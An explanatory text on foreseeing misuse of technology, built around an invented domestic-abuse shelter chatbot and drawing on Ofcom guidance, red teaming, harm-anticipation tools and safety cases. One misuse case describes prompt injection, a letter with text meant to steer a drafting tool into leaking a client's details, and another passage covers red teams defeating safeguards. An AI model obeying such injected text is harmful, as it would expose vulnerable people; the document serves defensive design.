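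In 2020, IBM published five principles for technology that resists coercive control, which can serve as prompts for finding misuses. They concern diversity, privacy and choice, gaslighting, security and data, and technical ability. The principle on gaslighting, which means making someone doubt her own memory or sanity, is the least familiar to engineers. Under this principle, products should make it obvious when somebody has used them remotely. If Martin uses his own computer to delete one of Claire's appointments, she should be able to see that someone deleted it, so that she doesn't conclude she imagined it.

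PenzeyMoog's process and IBM's principles are based on professional experience. No controlled study seems to have compared teams that used them with teams that did not.

### Abusability evaluations and Ofcom's guidance

An *abusability evaluation* measures how easily someone could do harm with a product. It resembles a usability test, in which a company watches people try to do something with its product and notes where they struggle, except that difficulty is the desired result. The term became more common in 2019, when Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called on companies to do such testing.

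Ofcom, the British regulator, adopted the idea of abusability evaluations in its February 2025 draft guidance, *A Safer Life Online for Women and Girls*. The draft defines them as tests of "how easy it is to abuse a tool or feature for harm", which point to ways of making abuse harder. For each harm on a list, such as stalking or intimate image abuse, the tester identifies which of a product's functions an abuser would probably use. The company then decides what to do about each function. If removing it would frustrate abusers and hardly bother anyone else, the company can remove it. If many people depend on it, as parents do on location sharing, the company can keep it and give users better information or safer default settings. Ofcom adds that defaults strongly influence people even when changing them takes one click.

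Ofcom's draft gives the example of a function for making and sharing lists of other users. People can use it to follow local journalists or favourite authors, but also to share a list of people with a particular characteristic so that a crowd can harass them. Ofcom suggests notifying people when a user adds them to a list, asking their permission first, or letting them remove themselves. In February 2017, Twitter stopped telling people when someone had added them to a list. Users objected that this would hide lists used for harassment from the people on them, and Twitter reversed the change within hours. A tester who briefly considered how a harasser could exploit the change would probably have seen the problem.

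Notifying people that they have been added to a list protects them less than asking their permission first, because the notification arrives after a harasser has shared the target's name. It can also alarm people whom a stranger has listed for a harmless reason. But asking permission would make legitimate lists slower to build, which may be why a company would prefer notification.

Ofcom published the final guidance on 25 November 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) lists its nine actions, including "conduct abusability evaluations and product testing". The final version also replaced the category "online domestic abuse" with "stalking and coercive control", which is an improvement because many stalkers have never lived with the people they stalk. Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) says the regulator expects companies to test new services and features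 for abusability before rolling them out.

Companies can ignore that expectation without breaking the law. SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) describes the guidance as a voluntary code without statutory force, and Ofcom (2026) says it sets out how platforms can "voluntarily go further". But the Online Safety Act does require a risk assessment before a significant change, and an abusability evaluation is one way to gather evidence for that assessment.

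Ofcom relies on publicity for the rest. *A safer life online for women and girls* (Dawes, 2025), an open letter from the regulator's chief executive, urged companies to act without delay and promised a report on how they had responded. Ofcom now expects to publish the report in summer 2027 and says it will consider recommending changes to the law if companies fall short. If they do, Ellie Butt of the domestic abuse charity Refuge wants the government to make the guidance enforceable. Until the report appears, nobody outside the companies can tell how many have run such an evaluation.

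The guidance also covers harms that disproportionately affect women and girls, because Parliament asked for that. The draft acknowledges that LGBTQ+ people and women from ethnic minorities face additional harms. It does not focus mainly on cases such as a gay boy whose blackmailer threatens to out him to his parents, but a company already checking how its product's functions could be used for stalking can check for outing with little extra work.

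### Red teaming by people who know the harm

*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. It needs a working version of the system, a set of goals for the attackers, and an agreed definition of success. The testers try to reach the goals, record what they did, and rate how serious each success is. The developers then fix the problems, and the testers try again. Red teaming produces evidence of what the system does, whereas a misuse case is only a prediction.

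The testers' background affects what they try. A security engineer would look for a way around the login, while an experienced advocate for survivors would remember abusers who rang the shelter sounding worried and polite, and would test whether the same approach works on the product. Ofcom's draft therefore recommends working with people who have supported survivors and with experts on how perpetrators behave. It also suggests repeating the tests even when the product has not changed, because abusers adapt.

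Testers' backgrounds also affect how they judge replies. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *STAR* (2024) that people who belonged to the group an attack had targeted were more likely than outsiders to rate a reply as breaking the rules. A team with no members of that group could therefore run a good attack, read a harmful reply, and mark it as a pass. The finding does not prove that members of a group find more attacks.

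Some tests would be unlawful or cruel. A company should not produce a fake sexual image of a real woman to learn whether its system can. Ofcom's draft describes an indirect test for public figures. Testers check whether the safeguards against sexual content hold and, separately, whether the system will make pictures of public figures. If the safeguards fail and the system makes those pictures, it could probably make sexual images of public figures too. The draft tells companies to take legal advice before trying anything more direct. Taylor Wessing notes that the government's December 2025 strategy promised a legal defence for AI developers and child protection agencies that test models.

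A clean result proves less than it appears to. Suppose that some way of asking gets an address out of the shelter assistant once in every hundred attempts. The probability that 300 attempts would all fail is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

so the testers would miss the weakness about one time in twenty. A man who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting the address, if each attempt were independent of the others. The calculation also assumes that the testers ask in the way he would. Three hundred attempts by engineers may contain none that resemble his.

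### Tools that suggest harms

Language models can identify possible harms faster than a workshop can. In 2023, Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which starts with a description of a planned system. It combines common ways in which AI goes wrong with the people who might suffer, and turns each combination into an unfinished story. Crowd workers and a language model complete the stories, producing a list of possible harms sorted by who suffers them.

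*RiskLens* (2026), which presents a more recent tool, describes AHA! as helping people reflect on how system failures may affect different people, so AHA! is better suited to finding malfunctions than misuse. A story that begins with a wrong answer will never reveal the danger of the hotel's booking assistant, which puts a guest at risk by answering her husband correctly.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool that developers can use while they are still writing the prompt for a new application. In one example, a developer is writing a prompt for an English-to-French translator. A symbol warns of possible risks, and clicking it opens a sidebar with news articles about related incidents and a model's suggestions of possible uses, including deliberate misuses, and harms. The developer can then expand and edit a diagram of uses, the people each use affects, and the harms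 to them.

Other tools rely more on what has already happened. BLIP collects the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, then summarises and sorts them. RiskLens ranks past incidents for a new product based on the product's technical, operational and user-facing features. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and classifies them by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. This classification would not help the shelter network much, because its assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act.

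*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that adds suggestions to an online whiteboard during a group session. The tool prompts GPT-4.1 for one risk at a time, in under ten words, with concrete details of how the harm happens. The prompt lists "Creates bias in the system" as unacceptable and a sentence about a program that underrates résumés with non-English names as acceptable. Workshop participants would do well to be equally specific, writing "a reminder shows the shelter's name on a locked phone" instead of "data could leak," so that an engineer knows what to fix.

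Researchers have also studied ways of prompting people without software suggestions. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), each student team filled in one of three published questionnaires about an imaginary video chatbot. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) concerns practitioners who think "responsible AI" (RAI) work is irrelevant to them. It tests "sticky stories", which are accounts of AI harms written to be concrete, severe and surprising.

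| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opdahl and Sindre | 28 and 35 people | Misuse cases against attack trees | More threats with attack trees |
| AHA! | Crowd workers and a model; interviews with 9 professionals | Crowd and model together against either alone | 4,113 harms in all; more varied when combined |
| BLIP | 15 computer science researchers | The tool against memory or a web search | More consequences, and more varied ones |
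| Wang and colleagues | 42 people who build AI prototypes | Farsight against existing resources | Better at finding harms unaided afterwards |
| *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* | 38 students | Their views before and after | Some changed their view of the risks |
| *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | 29 practitioners | Sticky stories against ordinary ones | More time spent, and a wider range of harms |

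These results favour giving people something to react to, particularly real cases, over asking them to think of misuses unaided. But the studies were small, and their participants may have been unusually keen. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* points out that motivated people are more likely to volunteer to test such tools, and that earlier studies did not control for this.

None of the six studies set out to measure how well people foresee stalking or outing. They also didn't check whether the harms on the longer lists later happened, or whether anyone built safeguards against them. Ofcom's draft supports abusability evaluations with research on how abusers use technology, but cites no trial comparing tested products with untested ones. The main reasons to use all these methods are therefore that they require few resources and that a few hours of thought would have prevented many disasters.

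Longer lists also take more time to read. AHA! listed about 820 possible harms for each of the five systems its makers tried it on. At a minute each, reading them would take nearly 14 hours per system. Some of the professionals Buçinca and colleagues interviewed worried that the tool would replace the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them.

### The shelter assistant from functions to measures

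A small team can combine the cheaper methods. For example, a caseworker, an engineer and an adviser from a domestic abuse charity could meet for a day to examine the shelter assistant. They would list its functions and write down how someone who wanted to hurt a client would use each one.

| Function | Purpose | The function reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The chat answers questions about beds and safety | Clients get help at night | Someone posing as a relative asks whether a client is there |
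| The chat remembers earlier conversations | A client need not repeat her story | Whoever holds the phone learns her plans |
| The chat sends reminders | Clients miss fewer appointments | A locked screen shows that she is seeing a lawyer |
| Staff search by name | A caseworker finds a court date | A worker finds an address for a friend |
| Staff search by description | A manager finds everyone who needs an Arabic interpreter | Someone gets a list of clients who share a sensitive trait |
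| The staff tool reads letters and drafts replies | Caseworkers save time | A letter contains text meant to steer the model |
| The staff tool drafts reports for funders | Managers save time | A reader recognises a client in an anonymous example |

The team can easily fix two of these immediately, by wording reminders as "You have an appointment at 3" and by leaving individual examples out of reports to funders. It writes a misuse case for each of the others.

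A woman who still lives with her husband uses their shared phone to ask the chat about a bed for Friday. While she is asleep, he opens the chat, asks what the earlier conversation was about, and learns that she is leaving and when.

At her husband's request, a man writes to the chat that he is frightened for his sister, gives her name, and asks whether she is safe with the network. If the chat can consult the case notes, even a reply that it cannot discuss her file would reveal that she has one.

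A worker's friend says that his wife has taken the children and asks for her address as a favour, saying he only wants to talk to her. The worker looks her up and gives it to him. The worker's activity on screen looks like ordinary work.

A client's former partner sends the network a long complaint, and a busy caseworker asks the staff tool to draft a reply. Part of the complaint is addressed to the model and meant to make it include the client's details in the reply. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can work because the model receives both the complaint and the network's instructions as text.

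An official arrives with an order for the names of clients who have no right to stay in the country. Caseworkers have recorded clients' immigration status in thousands of separate notes, which the staff tool can search in a minute.

The team rates each case from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity. For likelihood, 1 means less than once in ten years and 5 means every month. For severity, 1 is an annoyance, 3 is the loss of a home or a family's support, and 5 is death or serious injury. The ratings below are invented. A real team would base them on its incident records and on what its adviser has seen elsewhere.

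| Misuse case | Likelihood × severity | Measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared phone | 4 × 5 = 20 | The chat opens blank and keeps no history | He may watch her type or have monitoring software on the phone |
| The worried brother | 5 × 3 = 15 | The chat has no connection to the case notes | A receptionist may still confirm it by telephone |
| The favour | 2 × 5 = 10 | Staff open only their own clients' notes; a second worker approves access to an address | Her own caseworker already knows where she is |
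| The letter | 1 × 5 = 5 | The tool cannot open case notes while it is reading an outside document | The draft may still be misleading |
| The list | 1 × 5 = 5 | Staff cannot search across clients by sensitive trait | Someone can read the notes one by one |

Multiplying the two ratings is quick, but it can mislead. A team that dealt only with scores of 10 or more would ignore the letter and the list. These two score the same because the severity scale stops at 5, even though the letter endangers one client and the list might lead to the deportation of hundreds. The team should therefore find a safeguard for every case with a severity of 5, however unlikely, and record how many people each case could hurt.

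Designers then repeat the exercise on the measures themselves. If staff may open only their own clients' notes, a manager who wants to find a former partner can assign her case to himself. The tool can reduce this risk by notifying the previous caseworker whenever a client is reassigned. Blocking searches by sensitive trait would also prevent a nurse from looking up which clients need HIV medicine this week. The clinic could keep its own short list, which fewer people could open.

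Each misuse case can also serve as a test. In the case of the worried brother, testers ask the chat about 50 names from a set of made-up client files and 50 names that appear nowhere. Someone who sees only the replies then guesses which names belong to clients. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the chat is revealing who is a client, perhaps by a change of tone or a slower reply.

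### How averages mislead

Suppose the network runs the assistant for a year and finds that it has exposed 12 of its 12,000 clients. That is 0.1%, and a manager might reasonably report it as a good result. But suppose that 10 of the 12 are among the network's 40 transgender clients:

$$\frac{10}{40} = 25\% \qquad\qquad \frac{2}{11{,}960} \approx 0.017\%$$

A quarter of the transgender clients have been exposed, and their risk is about 1,500 times that of everyone else. This might have one simple cause, such as a tool that copies a client's former name from an old document into a letter to her landlord. The error has no effect on most clients, but it outs a transgender woman.

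The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 12 exposures had fallen at random, the expected number among the 40 would be 12 × 40 ÷ 12,000, or 0.04, and the probability of even one would be about 4%. A network that saw a single exposure in such a small group would have reason to look for a cause, and should not wait for ten.

Tests before release can hide the problem in the same way. If the testers try the assistant on 200 clients picked at random, the probability that none of them is transgender is

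$$\left(1 - \frac{40}{12{,}000}\right)^{200} \approx 51\%$$

About half the time, the test would include no members of the group that the assistant will out. The testers therefore have to include such clients deliberately and report the results for each group separately.

Counting by group is itself risky because the network would need to know which clients are transgender, and a label in every file would make the official's list easier to produce. Before release, testers can avoid this by using invented files, with former names in old letters and a wife in the emergency contact field. After release, the network could have someone review each exposure by hand and note whether a sensitive trait played a part, without labelling the other 11,988 clients. The network also needs to be careful about publishing the figures, because in a group of 40 even a percentage might let neighbours identify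 someone. Ofcom advises companies in its draft to share data about identity only for whole populations.

### The objection that this is guesswork

One objection to listing harms is that it is only guesswork, because a team can't list what it can't imagine. A team of comfortable people in their thirties will think of stolen passwords before it thinks of a father who has a right to see his son's records. The list then looks thorough, and the company may feel safer than it is.

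These methods do depend on imagination, but less than the objection claims. The shelter assistant has seven functions, and going through them all takes patience more than creativity. Abusers also repeat themselves, and tools such as BLIP and Farsight show developers past cases they have never heard of. An adviser who has worked in a refuge for ten years can supply experience the team lacks.

Records of past incidents also have gaps. Journalists write about famous victims and spectacular failures, while a teenager whose parents learn of his boyfriend from a chat history is unlikely to tell a reporter. A tool that draws on news articles will therefore tend to underestimate outing compared with fake images of celebrities.

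A team can even estimate roughly how much it has missed. Ecologists count fish by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and software engineers have used the same idea since the 1990s to estimate how many faults an inspection has overlooked. Suppose two teams examine the shelter assistant separately. One finds 20 misuses and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

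$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Between them the teams have found 25 misuses, so about five are probably still missing. If they had shared only five misuses, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have found half of them.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every misuse is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from the same office will think of the same obvious misuses, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Comparing the engineers' list with one made by caseworkers and former clients would be more informative. A small overlap would suggest that the engineers had missed many misuses, and the network would much rather learn this before the assistant opens than after a client's brother has misused it.

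## Building misuse analysis into development

A list of possible misuses written before the shelter assistant launches starts to go out of date as soon as someone changes the assistant. Suppose an engineer connects the client chat to the appointments calendar a few months later so clients can reschedule at night. The team had dealt with the worried brother by giving the chat no access to the case notes, but the calendar also contains clients' names. If he asks to move his sister's appointment and the chat offers him new times, he learns that she is a client. The engineer has broken no rule, and would have thought of the brother only if the network's routine required someone to reread the old misuse cases.

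### From concept to retirement

The network can build that routine by giving each stage of the project a question, a document that records the answer, a person who can stop the work, and a list of events that require the team to revisit the analysis. The safety lead in the table reports to the charity's trustees, not the project manager.

| Stage | Question | Document | Who can stop the work | What reopens the analysis |
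|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Who could use this to hurt a client, and is it still worth building? | A one-page threat model | The trustees | A new group of users, such as another charity's staff |
| Design | Which functions and data does it really need? | Misuse cases, each with a measure | The safety lead | A new tool or data source |
| Building | Does the software match the design? | A list of what each part can read and do | The safety lead | A change of model or supplier |
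| Testing | Can someone who knows a client well use it to find her? | Test results and a safety case | The safety lead | A failed test, or news of a new kind of abuse elsewhere |
| Release | Who bears the risk that remains? | A signed decision that lists the risk | The trustees | Opening the chat to more shelters |
| Operation | Who is getting hurt? | An incident log | Any worker on duty | An incident or a near miss |
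| Retirement | What data is left, and who can reach it? | A record of deletions | The data protection officer | A forgotten backup, or a merger |

Changes are easiest to make at the start. At the concept stage, the trustees can drop the search-by-description feature with one line in the minutes. After two years, managers will rely on it and oppose removing it.

Whoever promised a funder the release date should not hold the power to stop the release. During operation, a quick shutdown matters more than a senior person's approval, so the worker on duty should be able to switch off the chat alone at two in the morning, while switching it back on should require two people. A shutdown leaves clients without the chat at night, so the network needs a backup telephone line. It also has to accept some false alarms, because a worker who expects blame for one will hesitate when the danger is real.

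Repeating the whole analysis for every change would bring development to a halt. The team needs to review misuse after an incident or when it adds a tool, data source or user group, but not when it changes a button colour. It can usually start by checking whether each measure in the existing misuse cases still works, which might take an hour for five cases. A supplier's new model is easy to overlook because it can change the system's replies even when the network's own engineers have changed nothing.

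Retiring a chatbot safely deserves more attention than it gets. Several chatbots for survivors of abuse have already closed, including Hello Cass in Australia and rAInbow in South Africa, perhaps because they cost too much to maintain. A closed chatbot can leave behind logs, backups and copies held by suppliers. If its operator stops paying for the web address, anyone can buy it and answer survivors who return through an old bookmark. The operator should keep the address for years and use it to show a helpline number.

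### What governments and developers have published

Microsoft began requiring a software security routine called the Security Development Lifecycle in 2004. *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (Galinkin, 2022) proposed adapting it for AI. Proving mathematically that a program has no dangerous bugs can take more work than writing the program, so companies instead review the design, model the threats, pay testers to attack the product, and prepare for the problems they miss. Galinkin's design review questions include whether the company logs queries in a way that lets it find reported bad behaviour, and what the system does automatically after making a prediction.

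Galinkin reviews the design before modelling threats, because the range of possible threats is too broad to be useful until a system has been designed, but accepts that teams can reverse the order. For the shelter assistant, a short threat model should come first, because the team may decide not to build a function at all once it has listed the attackers. Galinkin's threat modelling considers harm that users do to other users and harm that the system itself might do. A target who has never used the system does not fit easily into either category.

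The main American guidance on deliberate misuse is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST revised the guidance after comments from more than 70 experts, and the second draft, from January 2025, is still the latest. NIST has been processing a further round of comments since March 2025, according to *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules.

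The draft's seven objectives for developers are to identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond to misuse, and publish an account of this work. Each practice comes with suggested documents, such as a list of threat profiles that name the attacker, the steps to the harm, and the steps where the model would help. A developer that cannot manage a risk adequately should change or delay the release. In comments on the first draft, the think tank IAPS asked for objectives that follow a model's life from before training to the analysis of incidents. The second draft keeps the seven objectives and matches them to stages in a diagram.

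Companies may ignore the guidance, but it could still matter in court. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) point out in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that courts and insurers may expect companies to follow NIST's broader AI framework as part of taking due care.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts fake sexual images of real people as misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But its detailed appendices on particular risks deal only with chemical and biological weapons and with cyberattacks. NIST's newest work concerns *uplift*, the extra ability that a system gives someone compared with the tools they already had. On 24 November, the agency opened a draft on measuring it for comment until February, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term.)

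*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process, which begins by identifying plausible routes to harm. The company then tests whether the model has the abilities those routes require, and adds safeguards only if it does. A red team that did not build the safeguards tries to defeat them. Its members have less time than real attackers, so they may get full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack.

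The ability test works for biological weapons, where a model may lack the necessary knowledge. It would stop almost no stalking, because any model that can search the web can look for an address. Shah and colleagues consider only harms large enough to hurt humanity significantly, for which nobody can wait to see examples before choosing safeguards. Developers can base safeguards against stalking on decades of examples.

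GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review of developers' practices, likewise covers only extreme misuse. It describes how pre-release evaluations affect both the conditions of release and the design of safeguards.

Anthropic described its own work more broadly in August 2025. Outside experts in subjects such as child safety test its policies by trying difficult requests, and the company uses the results to change its rules, its training or the product. Before the 2024 US election, for example, this testing showed that Claude could give outdated voting information, so Anthropic added a banner that sent users to a reliable source. Before the launch of a tool that operates a computer, tests showed that it could help people send spam, and Anthropic added the option to disable it for suspicious accounts. After release, programs check individual chats for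 violations, and a separate system groups summaries of many conversations to reveal patterns. Anthropic uses these patterns in its policy and training work.

The loop between monitoring and policy is sensible, but it depends on what Anthropic can see, mainly its users' side of events. If a man asks for help wording a message to "my wife" and uses it to lure her out of hiding, the chat may look harmless. The account also gives no figures for how often monitoring leads to a policy change.

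### Breaking a claim into parts

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author starts with a broad claim and divides it until each part is narrow enough to check. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a beginner cause harm on a large scale if it had no safeguards. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

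- The assistant does not raise the risk above a set threshold.
  1. It could do so only by helping beginners along one known route to harm.
  2. With safeguards, its help along that route keeps the risk below the threshold.
     - The developer fixes or restricts the assistant within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
     - The tests do not understate the risk. The test requests resemble real ones, the testers are more skilled than real beginners, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use.
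     - The forecast for the coming month is below the threshold.
  3. The safeguards stay in place.

This form is useful because a critic can challenge a single claim. For example, someone who doubts that the testers tried hard enough can examine the evidence that they did, which includes large payments for getting past the safeguards and a rule against testers with a financial interest in the company.

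A safety case can also make the people who write it complacent. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the plane's safety case was riddled with errors, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The shelter network should therefore give its safety case to a reviewer who wants to find flaws in it.

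### When the harm is one person's exposure

Clymer and colleagues admit that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave harms that happen quickly to future work. These limitations matter here because exposing a person can be quick and easy.

Their estimate of the risk that an assistant adds in a year shows why this matters:

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{safe}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

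Here $a$ is the number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage done by each success. The two $p$ terms are the chances of success after time $t$ with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers keep trying. Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. If an attacker needs $r$ answers, can make use of $Q$ a day, and spends $E(r)$ days getting past the safeguards, then work that would have taken $r/Q$ days takes

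$$\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)$$

Suppose a large-scale attack needs 60 answers, the attacker can use three a day, and getting past the safeguards takes half a day per answer. The safeguards then lengthen the work from 20 days to 50. If ten people try and five of them give up after 30 days, the safeguards have stopped those five. Finding a woman's address may need only one answer, which takes less than a day even with the safeguards, so all ten will get it. A half-day delay stops a man whose rage lasts an evening, but not one who has been searching for a year.

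The month allowed for repairs has the same weakness. A month was fast enough in a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, where the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards collapsed. But someone who has obtained a target's address may need only an hour to drive there, so the harm could happen long before the safeguards are repaired.

Shah and colleagues distinguish safety cases that rely on red teaming from those that rely on the system's inability to do the harm. For a general model, an inability argument weakens as the model improves. The shelter assistant's inability can come from missing data instead of missing skill, so a better model does not weaken the argument. The network could therefore claim that nobody can learn from the client chat whether a person is a client or where she is, and support this with four smaller claims:

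1. The chat cannot read the case notes or any other list of clients. Engineers check its permissions, then try to retrieve invented records that they have placed in each list.
2. The chat shows no earlier conversation. Testers reopen it on several kinds of phone and look.
3. The chat gives the same replies about clients and strangers. Testers try to guess from its replies which names belong to clients.
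4. Staff can switch the chat off within ten minutes. The network times a drill at three in the morning.

Connecting the chat to the calendar would make the first claim false, so the engineer could not release that change without revisiting the argument. The same argument would not work for a general assistant with web search, because the addresses it must be unable to access are already on the web.

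The tests also have to suit a specific target. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to compare a red team's expertise, resources and time with the attacker's and to make up for any gap. When the attacker is a former husband, what the testers lack is mostly his knowledge of the woman. The network can give them a page about an invented client, with her birthday, her mother's name, her first language and the way she writes, and ask them to impersonate her.

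After release, a lack of complaints proves little. If each incident has a 1% chance of reaching the network, which is roughly the rate at which abused children in UNICEF's survey told the police, a social worker or a helpline, the probability that 100 incidents produce no report at all is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

Shelter clients may be more willing to speak up than those children, but the network should still look for misuse itself. Caseworkers can ask clients at appointments whether anyone has learned something about them that he should not know. The network can also put a few invented clients in the case notes and investigate whenever someone looks them up without a reason.

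### Who helps to write the rules

Testing shows whether a system follows its policy, but not what the policy should be. People at risk will know of problems with the policy that others miss. For example, advice to call the police may be unsafe for a woman whose abusive husband is a police officer, or for one who fears deportation.

Researchers at RMIT University in Melbourne tried to include such knowledge in Umibot, a chatbot about image-based sexual abuse. This abuse includes taking, making or sharing intimate pictures of someone without consent, or threatening to share them. The researchers began work in 2021 and launched the chatbot in late 2022. They held three focus groups of up to eight feminist researchers, consulted seven people with expertise in lived experience and overlapping forms of discrimination, and ran two workshops with advisers who included survivors, technology companies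 and support services. They also interviewed survivors for 90 minutes each, including 30 minutes trying the chatbot.

The advice affected Umibot's design. Participants wanted a character with no definite race or gender, so the designers drew a figure that some people see as a robot and others as a woman in a headscarf. Umibot does not present the police as the first or only place to report abuse. It has a button for leaving the site quickly and keeps no record of conversations. The designers wrote more than 500 pages of answers instead of using a generative model like the one behind ChatGPT, because such a model might learn harmful material and repeat it to someone in distress.

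Umibot first asks whether users need help for themselves, need it for someone else, or are worried about something they have done. Only users in the first group can type freely. The others choose from buttons, partly because the designers had limited resources and partly because they wanted tight control over what perpetrators read. A perpetrator who claims to be a victim can type freely, but will still receive only answers that experts wrote in advance.

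By the time its makers described the project, Umibot had held over 3,380 conversations with more than 2,600 people. These counts don't show whether it helped them, and interviews and a survey on that question were still under way. Umibot keeps no transcripts, which protects users but makes evaluation harder because nobody can review the failed conversations. Interviews with survivors also continued after the launch, when changing the basic design would have been expensive.

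In Weidinger and colleagues' STAR study, the Google DeepMind work on how testers' backgrounds affect their judgements, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a model, or about 37 each. A program varied which rule each tester was told to try to break and which group to target, so that they did not all repeat the most obvious attacks. People from the targeted group and people outside it then rated the replies. When raters disagreed sharply, another person read their reasons and decided. The comparison between the two groups of raters concerned hateful and stereotyped language about race and gender, so it provides little evidence about stalking. But a company could use the same method to assign testers to try to make a model out someone or find someone's address.

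Critics of participation usually call it *tokenism*. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, described a ladder of eight degrees of participation. She counted informing, consulting and placating people as tokenism, because officials still made every decision. Most consultation on technology is tokenism in this sense. The shelter network could do better by giving a panel of former clients a veto over a few matters, such as new data sources, and publishing what the panel changed. A panel of six still cannot speak for 12,000 people, whose needs may conflict. For example, a refugee with a language barrier may want the chat to save her story, but a teenager whose father checks his phone needs his messages deleted.

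Testing can also retraumatise survivors. A woman who spends an afternoon writing messages as a violent husband may sleep badly for a week. Advocates can play the abuser instead, and survivors can work with invented cases, see the material in advance and stop at any time without losing their pay. The network should offer survivors a counsellor who does not report to the project. But excluding survivors for their own good would be wrong, because many want to do this work and can judge the risk for themselves.

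Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in 2020 that helping to design AI is work, and that companies often take it without recognition or pay. A former client who finds a dangerous flaw should earn the same day rate as a security consultant who finds one. The network should take care over how it pays, because a husband who sees the shelter's name on a joint bank statement could learn where his wife has been. Most asylum seekers in Britain are not allowed to take paid work, so the network needs legal advice before it offers them a fee. It should also keep participants' names out of launch publicity, and never use their approval to blame them if something goes wrong.

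### When the target never had an account

Suppose Claire has left Martin and is staying with her sister Ruth. Ruth has never used the shelter assistant, but her address is in Claire's file. One evening Martin appears outside Ruth's house, and she suspects that he got the address from the network.

Published guidance offers Ruth little. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that members of the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies, and that developers should have a formal process for handling their concerns "in a timely fashion", but it doesn't specify a number of hours. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists clearer responsibilities among "model developers, deployers, and users" as future work, but Ruth belongs to none of these groups.

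Ruth needs a telephone number and a web form that work without an account, and she should be able to ask an advocate to report for her. The form should ask what happened, whether anyone is in danger now, and how the network can contact her safely. The person who answers should be trained and have the authority to lock a file or switch off a function. The network cannot expect Ruth to know which company supplied the model, so it should take her report and contact the supplier itself.

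An abuser could use the same number. Martin might call and present himself as Ruth's worried husband to find out what the network knows. The person answering should act on a report before checking it, but reveal nothing until she has checked it. She can lock Claire's file to everyone except Claire's caseworker and save the log without confirming that the file exists. Then she can call Ruth back on the number in the file. A false report would only lock a few colleagues out of the file for an evening.

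How quickly the network responds should depend on the danger. These targets are invented, but a network could adopt something like them:

| What the caller reports | A person answers | The network acts |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker may know where someone is | Within 10 minutes, day or night | Within an hour, by locking the file and helping people move |
| A sensitive trait has reached a family or employer | Within an hour | The same day |
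| An impersonation or false statement, with no sign of danger | The next working day | Within 48 hours |

America's Take It Down Act gives online platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person in it. That deadline is useful for images but far too long for removing someone's address.

Next, the network has to find out how Martin learned where Claire was. The log may contain a look-up by one of his friends. If it doesn't, he may have followed Claire's car. The network should tell Ruth whatever it finds, because she has to decide whether to move. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends sharing verified reports with incident databases so that other developers can learn from them. Because a report could expose the sisters again, the network should wait to share it until both are safe, and should leave out the town, the dates and the family relationship.

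Finally, the team revisits its misuse cases. It had planned for attackers who wanted to find a client or learn something about her, but had not considered the relatives and friends whose addresses are also in the notes.

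## Limiting what sensitive data can reveal

Leaving a fact out of the records is the strongest safeguard against exposing it. This protects against hackers, nosy employees and court orders, even after a company changes owners or a country changes governments. Martin found Ruth's address in the shelter network's files because someone had recorded it, though Claire's caseworker could have reached Claire with just Ruth's phone number.

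*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. European and British data protection law requires organisations to do this, and to stop holding data that identifies people once it is no longer needed for that purpose. But a vague purpose such as "supporting clients" excludes almost nothing, because almost any fact might be useful one day. A stricter test is to keep a field only if someone can say who will use it, for which task, and until when.

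### What happens to stored data

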